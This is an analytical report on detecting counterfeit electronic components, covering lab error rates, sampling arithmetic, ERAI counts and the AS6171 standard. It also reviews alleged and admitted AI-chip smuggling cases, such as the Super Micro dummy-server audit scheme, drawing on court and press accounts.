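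Three of the 12 purchases, all memory chips, passed the die examination, so a buyer who had only opened the packages would have accepted them. One amplifier purchase failed because its dies, though the correct type, were inconsistent with one another. X-ray fluorescence caught the amplifiers and voltage regulators because their pins contained no lead, where the military specification required 3%. The other six purchases passed that test. None of the nine tests was electrical.

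These were sanded and re-marked parts, the kind inspectors know best. University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018) criticizes the test standards of the time for covering only recycled and re-marked parts. A later trial, which CALCE began in 2019 for the Defense Department with SMT as its partner, included clones. CALCE sent laboratories authentic and counterfeit parts without saying which were which. According to Richman (2022), the part of the study that followed the AS6171 standard used five part numbers, and laboratories recorded which of the standard's 69 listed defects they saw. Visual inspection again did particularly well.

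Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*, conclude that the standard's methods detect both re-marked and cloned parts. However, the laboratory detected two of the cloned part numbers from just a few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected.

Richman and colleagues describe their data as the first quantitative results on counterfeit testing, including how individual methods perform. By then, buyers had been paying for such tests for more than fifteen years. The study ended in December 2020, but the Defense Department's final report wasn't cleared for public release until July 2023, according to CALCE (2023).

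### When laboratories examine the same part

Results also depend on which laboratory does the work. *On The Limits of Test in Assuring the Integrity of Products* (2014), by Cohen and Lee of the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a trial in which 11 laboratories each received one counterfeit part and one authentic part. One laboratory called the counterfeit authentic, two called the authentic part counterfeit, and another couldn't reach a conclusion. Cohen and Lee report error rates of 18% for missed counterfeits and 28% for false alarms. These rates match the counts only if the undecided laboratory is treated as wrong about both parts.

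Eleven answers about two parts are too few for a reliable error rate, but other trials also found frequent errors. Foster (2022), who supervised the Defense Logistics Agency's program for discontinued parts, reports that error rates in several such comparisons were typically above 10% and as high as 64%. Laboratories with high staff turnover were less accurate. Those that received detailed feedback seemed to improve from year to year, which suggests that much of the error comes from training and judgment, and that better equipment alone wouldn't remove it.

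False alarms matter most when counterfeits are rare. The Defense Logistics Agency's own testing found counterfeits in at least 1.3% of its purchases, and by some measures as many as 8.6%, according to Cohen and Lee. If 13 lots in every 1,000 are counterfeit and laboratories make errors at the rates in the 11-laboratory trial, they would catch about 11 of the 13 but also flag 28% of the 987 genuine lots, or about 276. Only one "suspect" finding in 27 would be correct. Laboratories probably do better in practice, since they can ask the manufacturer about a doubtful part, but even a much lower false-alarm rate would produce more false findings than true ones.

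AS6171 is meant to match the amount of testing to the risk. A buyer scores the risk of the part, the supplier and the product the part will go into, and the score sets a target confidence for the tests. CALCE lists the targets as 0.90 for critical risk, 0.80 for high and 0.65 for moderate. This confidence is projected from the choice of tests, and Foster warns that actual results can differ significantly depending on how well a laboratory carries out the tests and interprets the findings.

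### What a random sample can miss

A laboratory that opens packages or soaks parts in hot solvent can examine only a sample of the lot. Under AS6171, the lot passes only if the sample contains no counterfeits, according to a checklist from PJLA, which accredits laboratories. But a small sample can easily contain none even when the lot contains many.

Take a lot of 1,000 chips with 50 counterfeits, from which a laboratory draws 20 at random. The chance that the first chip is genuine is 950 in 1,000. If it is, 949 of the remaining 999 chips are genuine, and so on down to the twentieth. The chance of drawing only genuine chips is the product of those 20 fractions:

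950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 931/981 ≈ 0.355

The sample misses every counterfeit about 35% of the time. If the lot contains only five counterfeits, the calculation becomes:

995/1,000 × 994/999 × … × 976/981 ≈ 0.904

The sample now misses every counterfeit about 90% of the time. The laboratory would need to test 44 chips in the first lot and 369 in the second for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

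The chance of missing every counterfeit depends mainly on how many components are tested and what share are counterfeit. The size of the lot makes little difference. A typical Defense Logistics Agency lot has 168 components, and if eight of them are counterfeit, a sample of 20 will also contain none of them about 35% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the test always recognizes a counterfeit. If it recognizes only 82% of counterfeits, as in the 11-laboratory trial, the chance of passing the lot with 50 counterfeits rises from 35% to about 43%. The calculations also assume a random sample, which a buyer doesn't get by taking chips from the ends of a reel, where counterfeiters often put the genuine ones.

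Cohen and Lee use similar arithmetic to argue that testing can't replace a trustworthy supplier. Modern manufacturers deliver chips with roughly 100 defects per million. To show with 90% confidence that another source is as good, a buyer would have to test more than 23,000 chips without finding a bad one. The argument is sound for suppliers but too pessimistic for a single lot, because a buyer could check a box of 168 chips for counterfeits by testing every chip, if a reliable, non-destructive test existed.

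### Mixed lots

A seller can exploit these odds by mixing counterfeits into a mostly genuine lot, which Cohen and Lee call "salting". The table gives the chance that a random sample from a lot of 1,000 contains no counterfeits. A buyer of expensive chips might be willing to open only three.

| Counterfeits in the lot | 3 chips opened | 20 chips opened | 100 chips opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
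| 500 | 12% | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% |
| 100 | 73% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 50 | 86% | 35% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 59% |

Suppose a counterfeiter has 1,000 relabeled chips. If they make up one entire lot, the buyer will detect the fraud on opening the first chip. If the counterfeiter divides them among 20 lots, with 50 counterfeits and 950 genuine chips in each, buyers who open three chips per lot will accept about 17 of the 20 lots and receive about 860 counterfeits.

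The counterfeiter would need 19,000 genuine chips to do this and would earn only an honest broker's margin on them. The chips may also be impossible to find if the maker has discontinued the part. Mixing in only a few counterfeits therefore makes more sense for a seller who already has genuine chips and wants to stretch the supply. A half-and-half mixture needs far fewer genuine chips, but opening three packages would reveal a counterfeit 88% of the time.

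Cohen and Lee state that salting has been observed with counterfeits, and Northrop Grumman concluded that only some of the memory chips from its broker were suspect. VisionTech did not mix its main delivery to a buyer, but provided a clean sample by sending a few authentic chips first.

Some of the lots GAO bought were mixed in another way. SMT opened two samples from one purchase of memory chips and found a competitor's markings on the dies, one with a copyright date of 1986 and the other 1992. A purchase of multiplexers contained two kinds of die, at least one of which was wrong for the part number. The manufacturer of the voltage regulators told SMT that dies from two production runs in one assembly lot would be "very unusual".

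Mixtures like these probably came from scrap that workers had sorted by shape. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, by Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, points out that re-marking can make such a lot look uniform, but the differences inside the packages remain. These differences help the inspector, because chips with the same lot code should match. Salting a genuine lot with counterfeits hinders the inspector only if the counterfeits resemble the genuine chips closely enough that nobody notices two groups.

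Non-destructive tests reduce the sampling problem because a laboratory can apply them to every part. SMT usually inspects the whole lot visually and by X-ray, but examines only two parts under the electron microscope. The laboratory can then open the parts that look odd. In one of GAO's amplifier purchases, SMT chose five samples to open because the markings on their sides were inconsistent. Choosing suspicious parts should find more counterfeits than the table's figures for a random sample, but it won't help against a counterfeit that looks like the chips around it.

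### When testing is worth its cost

Cohen and Lee put the cost per lot at about $2,000 for a simple incoming test and $7,500 for more thorough testing at an outside laboratory. NTS's *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs*, a test company's sales page, quotes $800 to $2,000 for a lot of fewer than 200 parts, depending on whether the problem is visible or requires destructive analysis. Time can be a tighter constraint than money, since some tests take several hours per part, according to the University of Florida slides.

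Electrical tests of complex chips can cost more because a laboratory without the manufacturer's help has to develop its own tests. *How to Spot a Counterfeit* (Akhoundov, 2020) describes running a known good chip in the customer's equipment to record the signals that a suspect chip should reproduce. Electrical testing was decisive in the case it discusses. All 49 samples of a part sold under the Analog Devices name failed with a low output voltage, and the die wasn't the company's.

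Whether such testing saves money depends on how often lots are counterfeit and how much a missed one costs. Cohen and Lee compare the expected loss without testing to the loss with it, which includes the price of the test and about $1,000 to deal with each suspect lot. They use the error rates from the 11-laboratory trial and assume a missed counterfeit costs $2.7 million, the repair bill for the THAAD mission computers.

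| Share of lots that are counterfeit | Expected loss per lot without testing | Expected loss per lot with testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, the low estimate for the Defense Logistics Agency | $35,100 | $8,605 |
| 0.01%, their upper estimate for authorized sources | $270 | $2,328 |

On these assumptions, a $2,000 test pays for itself when more than about one lot in 1,000 is counterfeit. That threshold depends heavily on the $2.7 million cost of a missed counterfeit. If the cost is only $27,000, perhaps because the buyer makes office equipment, the test pays for itself only when more than about one lot in ten is counterfeit. Most commercial buyers may therefore be acting sensibly when they test very little, and their purchases give counterfeiters a market that better laboratories won't eliminate.

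The model also assumes that a lot is either all counterfeit or all genuine. Mixing counterfeit parts into a genuine lot (salting) would raise the rate of missed counterfeits well above 18%, so testing would save less than the table shows.

### What ERAI's counts measure

ERAI's annual reports are the longest public series on suspect parts. ERAI counted 768 in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The total rose to 1,055 in 2024, the highest since 2015 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*), then fell to 748 in 2025.

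Most of the rise in 2024 came from one batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies, which the US government reported in May. Two months earlier, Steve Kim had pleaded guilty to selling counterfeit fans to the Defense Logistics Agency, but Akhoundov doesn't say whether the two were connected. Without the fans, the 2024 total is 807, the rise that year is 3% instead of 34%, and the fall in 2025 is 7% instead of 29%.

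The mid-year count was easy to misread. An October 2024 interview in SMT007 Magazine reported roughly 800 incidents by June, well ahead of the previous year, but only about 250 more followed in the second half.

Even without such distortions, the count couldn't measure how common counterfeits are, because nobody knows how many parts companies inspected to find them. Reports could double because counterfeits doubled, testing doubled or a new member began reporting everything it found. The count also omits undetected counterfeits. About 31% of the 2025 reports concerned parts that were merely nonconforming, and a report of one bad chip seems to count the same as a report of ten thousand. The Senate committee's total of about 1,800 cases has similar limits.

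The companies that report are also unrepresentative. In 2025, independent distributors made 48% of the reports and test laboratories another 32%, while makers of finished equipment made less than 1%, according to Akhoundov. The mix changes considerably from year to year. In 2023, distributors made 63.5% of the reports (Akhoundov, 2024, *2023 Annual Report*). These figures don't include counterfeits that a factory finds in a failed product and throws away without reporting them.

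Global chip sales grew by almost 26% in 2025 while reports to ERAI fell. Akhoundov suggests this may be because high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit, drove about 35% of the growth. That is plausible, but the brokers and laboratories that supply most of ERAI's reports may also see few such components, in which case counterfeits among them would be slow to appear in the reports.

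### Did counterfeiting move elsewhere?

Better inspection could reduce counterfeiting or push it toward parts, brands and buyers that get less attention. ERAI's figures should show some sign of a large shift. The table leaves the fan assemblies out of the 2024 figures, on the assumption that ERAI had classed them as neither active nor obsolete.

| Year | Parts reported | Active parts | Obsolete parts | Parts from newly reported brands |
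|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 786 | 46% | 46% | No figure |
| 2024 | 1,055 | 27% | 43% | 29% |
| 2024 without the fans | 807 | about 36% | about 56% | about 8% |
| 2025 | 748 | 36% | 60% | 10% |

Counterfeiters target active parts, which the maker still produces. These made up over a third of the reports in 2025, and Akhoundov rightly warns buyers not to assume they are safe. But their share was higher in 2023, so the figures don't show counterfeiters moving from obsolete parts to active ones. The figures also seem to conflict with Wagner's view that the vast majority of counterfeits imitate devices still in production. Both could be right if buyers inspect obsolete parts from brokers more often and therefore catch a larger share of the counterfeits among them.

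The evidence on brands is slightly stronger. Of the brands reported in 2025, 23% were new to ERAI, up from 21% the year before. Parts from new brands rose from about 62, excluding the fans, to about 76. The new brands included Raspberry Pi, the server maker Super Micro Computer and the connector maker Omnetics, which learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had made. This suggests that counterfeiters will copy niche brands, but they may have copied these brands before anyone reported them to ERAI. The increase of 14 parts could also easily have come from a few laboratories starting to test a wider range of products.

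There is even less evidence about buyers. The US defense rules might have pushed counterfeiters toward commercial or foreign customers, but ERAI's annual reports don't break down the parts by the buyer's industry. The share of reports to ERAI from organizations outside the United States barely changed, from 59% in 2023 to 61% in 2025.

The clearest change in the data followed a shortage. ERAI reported 165 capacitors in 2019, when capacitors were scarce, and six in 2024. In 2025 the number rose to about 28, almost 4% of reports. Counterfeiters seem to respond quickly when buyers are desperate for a component, whatever tests are in use. There is no comparable sign that inspection has driven them from one product to another, though changes in who tests and who reports could hide a gradual shift.

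### The slow revision of AS6171

Counterfeiters can change their coatings and markings at any time, but the standard laboratories follow to detect them is revised slowly. According to SAE International, the 2018 edition of that standard, AS6171, was still in force in April 2026, and its separate document on visual inspection and resurfacing dated from 2017.

According to Das, the revised method for acoustic imaging passed its ballot in December 2020 but was still waiting, more than five years later, for SAE to release the full update. The target confidence levels depend on a document used to work out how well a group of tests covers the known defects, and that document had not yet gone to a ballot. By comparison, SMT took six months to find a practical solvent for the acetone-resistant coating.

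Releasing the documents together is useful because they refer to one another and a laboratory needs consistent definitions of a defect. Laboratories can adopt a new technique before the standard includes it, but a buyer who orders "testing to AS6171" may get only the published methods, and a counterfeiter can buy the same documents. NTS warns that listing specific tests on a purchase order helps counterfeiters work out how to evade them. NTS has a commercial interest here because it sells broader testing, but the warning is reasonable, especially when the list stays the same for eight years.

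The documents awaiting release included a new one on assemblies, such as complete circuit boards. Das's slides already showed a suspect network card beside a genuine one.

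## What have AI chip smugglers done to pass inspections?

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan say that smugglers have used false statements, new stickers and nonworking replica servers to try to defeat custody checks, which establish where a chip is and who holds it. Export officials seldom share the component buyer's doubt about whether a part is genuine, because an AI server comes straight from a known manufacturer. They want to know whether the server is still in the country and with the company named in its export papers.

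### The export rules behind the inspections

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US license to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement also covers Hong Kong and servers that contain the chips. Until recently, exporters could send the same hardware to some Southeast Asian countries without a license. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the declared destinations were Malaysia and Singapore. A smuggler therefore needed a company in such a country that would claim to be the end user, the customer that keeps and runs the hardware.

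A seller breaks the law if it knows its servers will be sent on to China, even if it first ships them somewhere legal. Sellers therefore have good reason to ask for end-user statements and to audit large customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, also sends officers to inspect goods after delivery, a check called post-shipment verification.

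BIS tightened the rules on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are generally exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

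The new rule also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Exporters need a license for any data center that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of computing speed. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The license requirement lets officials refuse a sale, but it doesn't help an inspector in a warehouse decide whether the servers there are real.

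### $2.5 billion of orders from one customer

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men deceived it.

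The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

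In January 2025 the US government announced new export restrictions that would take effect on May 13, and Liaw began pressing for faster shipments. "Let us run fast before May 13!" he wrote to a Company-1 executive, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. The restrictions were apparently part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May that it would not enforce that rule.

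Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) said that it is OBON Corp. of Bangkok, a key company in Thailand's national AI effort, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the final customers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify this, and Alibaba has denied receiving the banned hardware.

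Super Micro's controls required evidence that Company-1 would keep the servers. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records to show that it was the end user. They also produced false leases to make it seem to have enough data-center space for everything it was buying, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Brokers forge certificates of conformance to misrepresent a chip's history, but these alleged documents misrepresented what would happen to the servers after the sale, which is harder to check because it hasn't happened yet when the sale is made.

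### 2,107 servers in three warehouses

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's staff. The Chinese broker Hong Dark had used a similar method when it chose the 18 chips that its American customer would test, but Chang would not have needed to control the sample if the auditor was willing to overlook problems.

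Super Micro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers had gone to China by then, and that Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with nonworking replicas. Gerut puts the number of replicas in the hundreds, while the Justice Department puts it in the thousands. Sun expected to need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

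The audit covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. During the audit, one of the compliance auditors was off site, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun sent that auditor photos and videos of the staged servers, according to the California broadcaster KION. When Sun reported that the audit had gone smoothly, Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

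These accounts of the audit describe a count and some pictures. They don't mention anyone switching on a server, opening its case or connecting a computer to identify the chips inside. A non-working replica would have failed any of those tests, so probably nobody tried them on one.

Counting boxes is an understandable way to audit a warehouse, because a server with eight AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts and a storage building may not have the power or cooling to run even a few. But auditors should have asked why the servers were still in boxes, since a company that pays hundreds of thousands of dollars for a scarce server normally wants to use it. The false leases may have been meant to explain this by suggesting that the servers were waiting for space in a data center.

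### Stickers and a hair dryer

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification. Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, which EconoTimes dates to December 18, the day before the inspection. Gerut reports that Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

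Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* states that the serial numbers came off the real servers. The Justice Department says only that the men removed stickers and attached them to the boxes and the dummies. The origin of the stickers may not have mattered much, because an inspector checking them against Super Micro's delivery list could not tell a copied serial number from an original. Component counterfeiters exploit the same weakness when they print the lot code from a genuine certificate on fake chips.

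The Justice Department says that the men staged the servers "in an attempt to pass" the inspection but doesn't give the result, so it is unclear whether the officer was deceived.

It also doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious, and neither does the fuller release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS froze all shipments to the intermediary and had not lifted the freeze when prosecutors filed the indictment in March. The government had therefore acted on its suspicions before it charged anyone. Much of the published evidence consists of the defendants' messages and the camera footage. Prosecutors have not said that a technical examination of the servers helped expose the scheme.

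### What has anyone admitted?

Sun pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan on October 8, 2026. He pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March indictment had charged him with the first three but not obstruction. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, which cannot be right because *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plea on October 10.

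Sun pleaded guilty, admitting that he took part in the conspiracies. The reports don't specify which details he confirmed in court, so the claims about the hair dryer, the shuttle bus and entertaining the auditor are still best described as allegations. According to EconoTimes, his plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027.

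Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Sun's plea doesn't establish anything against Liaw. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and is still a fugitive.

### A brand that didn't exist

Alan Hao Hsu, the defendant in the Houston case, founded Hao Global in 2014 but did little with it until October 2024, when it started buying Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company, operating from a vacant office suite, had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth by May 2025. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a license. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Hsu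 and the company pleaded guilty, in what prosecutors described as the first conviction for smuggling AI chips.

Hsu mainly relied on false shipping papers. He routed goods through Singapore and Malaysia and described one shipment as "Computer Servers". Other descriptions included "adapter modules" and "adapter cards", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Despite the false papers, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

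The relabeling is part of a related case against Fanyue Gong of New York. Prosecutors accuse him of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with ones for SANDKYAN, a company that didn't exist. An undercover agent watched the work in a New Jersey warehouse on May 12, 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Whereas component counterfeiters add a respected brand to raise a part's price, Gong's workers allegedly removed one of the industry's most valuable brands because anyone who saw it while examining the shipment would have had a reason to ask about a license.

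New labels would not have fooled anyone who plugged the equipment in, because a graphics processor reports its maker and model to the connected computer regardless of its label. Programmable logic chips similarly return an identity code.

Smugglers and their customers seem to have cared about authentication too. Hsu traveled from Houston to North Carolina to look at the first chips before they shipped. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Beijing-owned Virginia company, with helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabeled goods and telling them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. The inspectors were presumably meant to assure a buyer that the mislabeled goods were real Nvidia processors. Gong and Yuan had been arrested but not convicted when prosecutors announced the cases in December 2025.

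### Taiwan's 130 B300 servers

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes, reports that Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary had stricter rules for these servers. The subsidiary sold them only to buyers on an approved list, who had to promise not to resell or re-export them to forbidden customers. An order for eight or more also triggered an on-site inspection by representatives of both companies.

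Flying Tiger Tech, a server trading firm, got onto the list and declared it would install 130 servers in Taiwan. It ordered them through Albatron Technology, an established Super Micro distributor, and this allegedly kept Super Micro from looking closely at Flying Tiger. Prosecutors say 74 of the 130 reached China, according to EconoTimes.

According to Digitimes, insiders defeated the system. The inspection threshold was not the weak point, since the order was more than sixteen times that size. An authorized distributor can vouch for where a component came from, but in the Taiwanese case the manufacturer needed to know about the customer, and an intermediary, however respectable, made that harder to find out.

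Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that it was also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, and complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### A real-estate firm and a failed Thai order

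Two other US cases involve only paperwork. In the first, defendants in Florida allegedly bought Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never been involved in a real-estate deal. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes falsified paperwork and fake contracts, and reports that 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later exports. Government Accountability Office investigators had also used an invented company to gain access to two component-trading platforms.

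A larger attempt failed. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California manufacturer. He signed a certificate saying they were not bound for China, which prosecutors say was false. When the manufacturer reviewed the order, English asked it to copy two associates on its emails. The manufacturer noticed that one associate, Stanley Yi Zheng, had a company in China, and remarked that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list. The chipmaker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers.

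According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, one of the three defendants suggested in a group chat that their company needed a better website and more details about its customers. "I fake these weeks ago," English answered. All three are presumed innocent unless convicted. The checks that stopped them were simple, but the checkers looked for evidence that the buyer had not supplied. By contrast, when the Defense Logistics Agency asked Steve Kim where his fans came from, it got documents he had written himself.

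### The genuine article leaves and the false one stays

Most of these acts have a close counterpart in the component trade, but the purpose has often been turned around.

| Alleged or admitted act | Counterpart in components | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers in a warehouse | Packages with no die or the wrong die | The inspector gets the dummy and the customer gets the real server |
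| Serial stickers on the dummies | False part numbers, grades and date codes | The sticker is a claim about location, not quality |
| SANDKYAN labels | A respected brand on an inferior part | The false brand makes the goods look less valuable |
| False end-user records and leases | False certificates and tracing documents | The papers misstate where the goods will go, not where they came from |
| A "friendly" auditor, and photos for an absent one | A seller's chosen sample or edited test report | The deception reaches the inspector as well as the evidence |
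| Approved buyers and distributors as fronts | Chains of brokers | The front deceives the seller instead of the buyer |

Buyers who receive counterfeit components eventually uncover many of the frauds. Northrop Grumman investigated its memory chips because two boards failed, and L-3 Communications sent chips to a tester after its failure rate tripled. In the Super Micro case, however, the genuine servers allegedly went to the buyers, and the dummies stayed behind for the inspector. A customer in China with a working Nvidia server has no reason to complain, and the company storing the dummy knows it is fake and never tries to use it.

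A dummy can be much cruder than a counterfeit chip, which has to work in somebody's equipment, at least for a while. The dummy only has to look right during an inspection that its owner knows about in advance.

Inspectors of AI chips also have some advantages over buyers of old components, who often can't find a genuine part for comparison and may have to destroy samples to test them. Super Micro was auditing its own product, so it knew exactly what it had built and which serial numbers it had shipped. It could also have tested a server by turning it on, which wouldn't have damaged it.

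Mixing real and fake goods also works less well for smugglers than for component counterfeiters. If half of the 2,107 units had been dummies and the auditors had switched on five at random, the chance of finding no dummies would have been about 3%. To have an even chance of passing, the smugglers would have had to leave about 87% of the servers in place and send only 13% to China. A component seller can mix a few counterfeits into a genuine lot and still earn something on the rest, but a smuggler who does the same has to buy many servers that stay unsold in the warehouse.

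The calculation holds only if the auditors turn up and choose at random, and nobody moves real servers from one warehouse to the next ahead of them.

### Why were the tricks so cheap?

At about $227,000 per server, the price in the failed Thai order, 2,107 servers would be worth roughly $480 million, and servers with newer chips probably cost more. The alleged deceptions cost very little by comparison. They included a sticker with an invented name, SANDKYAN. The dummies required boxes, labels and about a hundred people, and the final adjustments before a federal inspection were made with a hair dryer.

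In the US charges, prosecutors don't accuse anyone of altering a processor's silicon or moving it to another board to get past an inspector. The reason may be weak inspections more than a lack of skill, since the defendants didn't need a better method if inspectors were only going to count boxes and read labels. Component counterfeiters behaved similarly, because crude resurfacing was good enough for customers who didn't examine chips closely on arrival.

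Weak tests only partly explain the August audit, though. An auditor who is away from the warehouse can't switch anything on, and a friendly auditor may not want to. Prosecutors don't suggest that the BIS officer in December was compromised, so a power-on test might have made more difference in that inspection. Super Micro's compliance staff had rightly held shipments and ordered a second, stricter audit, but if the indictment is correct, they were working against a co-founder of the company and the head of its Taiwan office.

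The evidence is also biased toward careless smugglers, because investigators find them more easily. Someone who forged better equipment, or who left no messages about it, might not appear in any indictment. Investigators may be improving too, since Washington has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026).

### Did a government direct any of this?

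In its releases on the Super Micro, Florida and Thai cases, the Justice Department does not allege that the Chinese government ordered, paid for or protected the smuggling. Jay Clayton, the US attorney whose office brought the Super Micro case, said the defendants acted to "drive sales and generate revenues". KEDT reported that prosecutors in Houston did not speculate about whether foreign governments were involved.

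Some of the money came from China. Hsu received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties there, and the Florida defendants allegedly received $3.89 million. The Florida indictment also describes China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use it in its armed forces. This shows that the state wanted such chips, but Chinese companies wanted them too and could have paid for them without the state telling them to.

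Singh's press article *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* comes closest to linking an intelligence service to chip purchases. It calls a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, an "alleged Chinese spy". Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China. The description of the executive doesn't come from a court record, and even if it is accurate, it would not show that an intelligence service arranged the purchases.

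To convict someone of exporting chips without a license, prosecutors have to prove what the defendant knew and did, but not who ultimately wanted the chips. The lack of an allegation that a government was involved is therefore not strong evidence that none was.

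## What changes when a state backs the evasion?

AI chip smugglers have allegedly succeeded with inexpensive tricks. A party with more resources could do much more, but would need a reason to. For a broker who sells counterfeit components, that reason is profit, and a short formula describes most of the broker's decision about whether to do more.

### When better evasion pays

Suppose a counterfeiter can buy equipment that makes its parts harder to detect. Let C be the cost of the equipment, V the value of one lot, p₀ the chance that a buyer accepts a lot now, and p₁ the chance after the improvement. Over n lots, the equipment pays for itself if:

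n × (p₁ − p₀) × V > C

In an invented example, a lot is worth $40,000 and the equipment raises its chance of acceptance from 30% to 80%. The counterfeiter earns 0.5 × $40,000, or $20,000, more per lot on average. If the equipment costs $500,000, the counterfeiter has to offer 25 lots to recover the money.

A counterfeiter also has to offer its lots before inspectors catch up. SMT Corporation took six months to find a practical solvent for the coating that resisted acetone. A counterfeiter who offered one lot a week would barely have broken even by then.

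The calculation changes if the counterfeiter can sell to a less careful buyer. Suppose another buyer pays only $30,000 a lot but accepts 80% of lots made the old way. Those lots earn $24,000 on average from this buyer, compared with $12,000 from the careful one. Lots made with the new equipment would earn $32,000 on average from the careful buyer. That is a gain of only $8,000 a lot, so the counterfeiter needs 63 lots to recover the cost of the equipment. If the less careful buyer paid the full $40,000, the equipment would add nothing to the counterfeiter's earnings.

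Buyers who did little testing were easy to find in 2012. The Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed test reports from about 1,800 cases and found that some companies used strong solvents or opened samples, while others accepted parts after only a basic functional test. A broker might also have gained little from better counterfeits. VisionTech refunded only about 6% of its receipts, so perfect counterfeits would have saved it about $1 million in three years, plus whatever it lost when unhappy customers stopped ordering.

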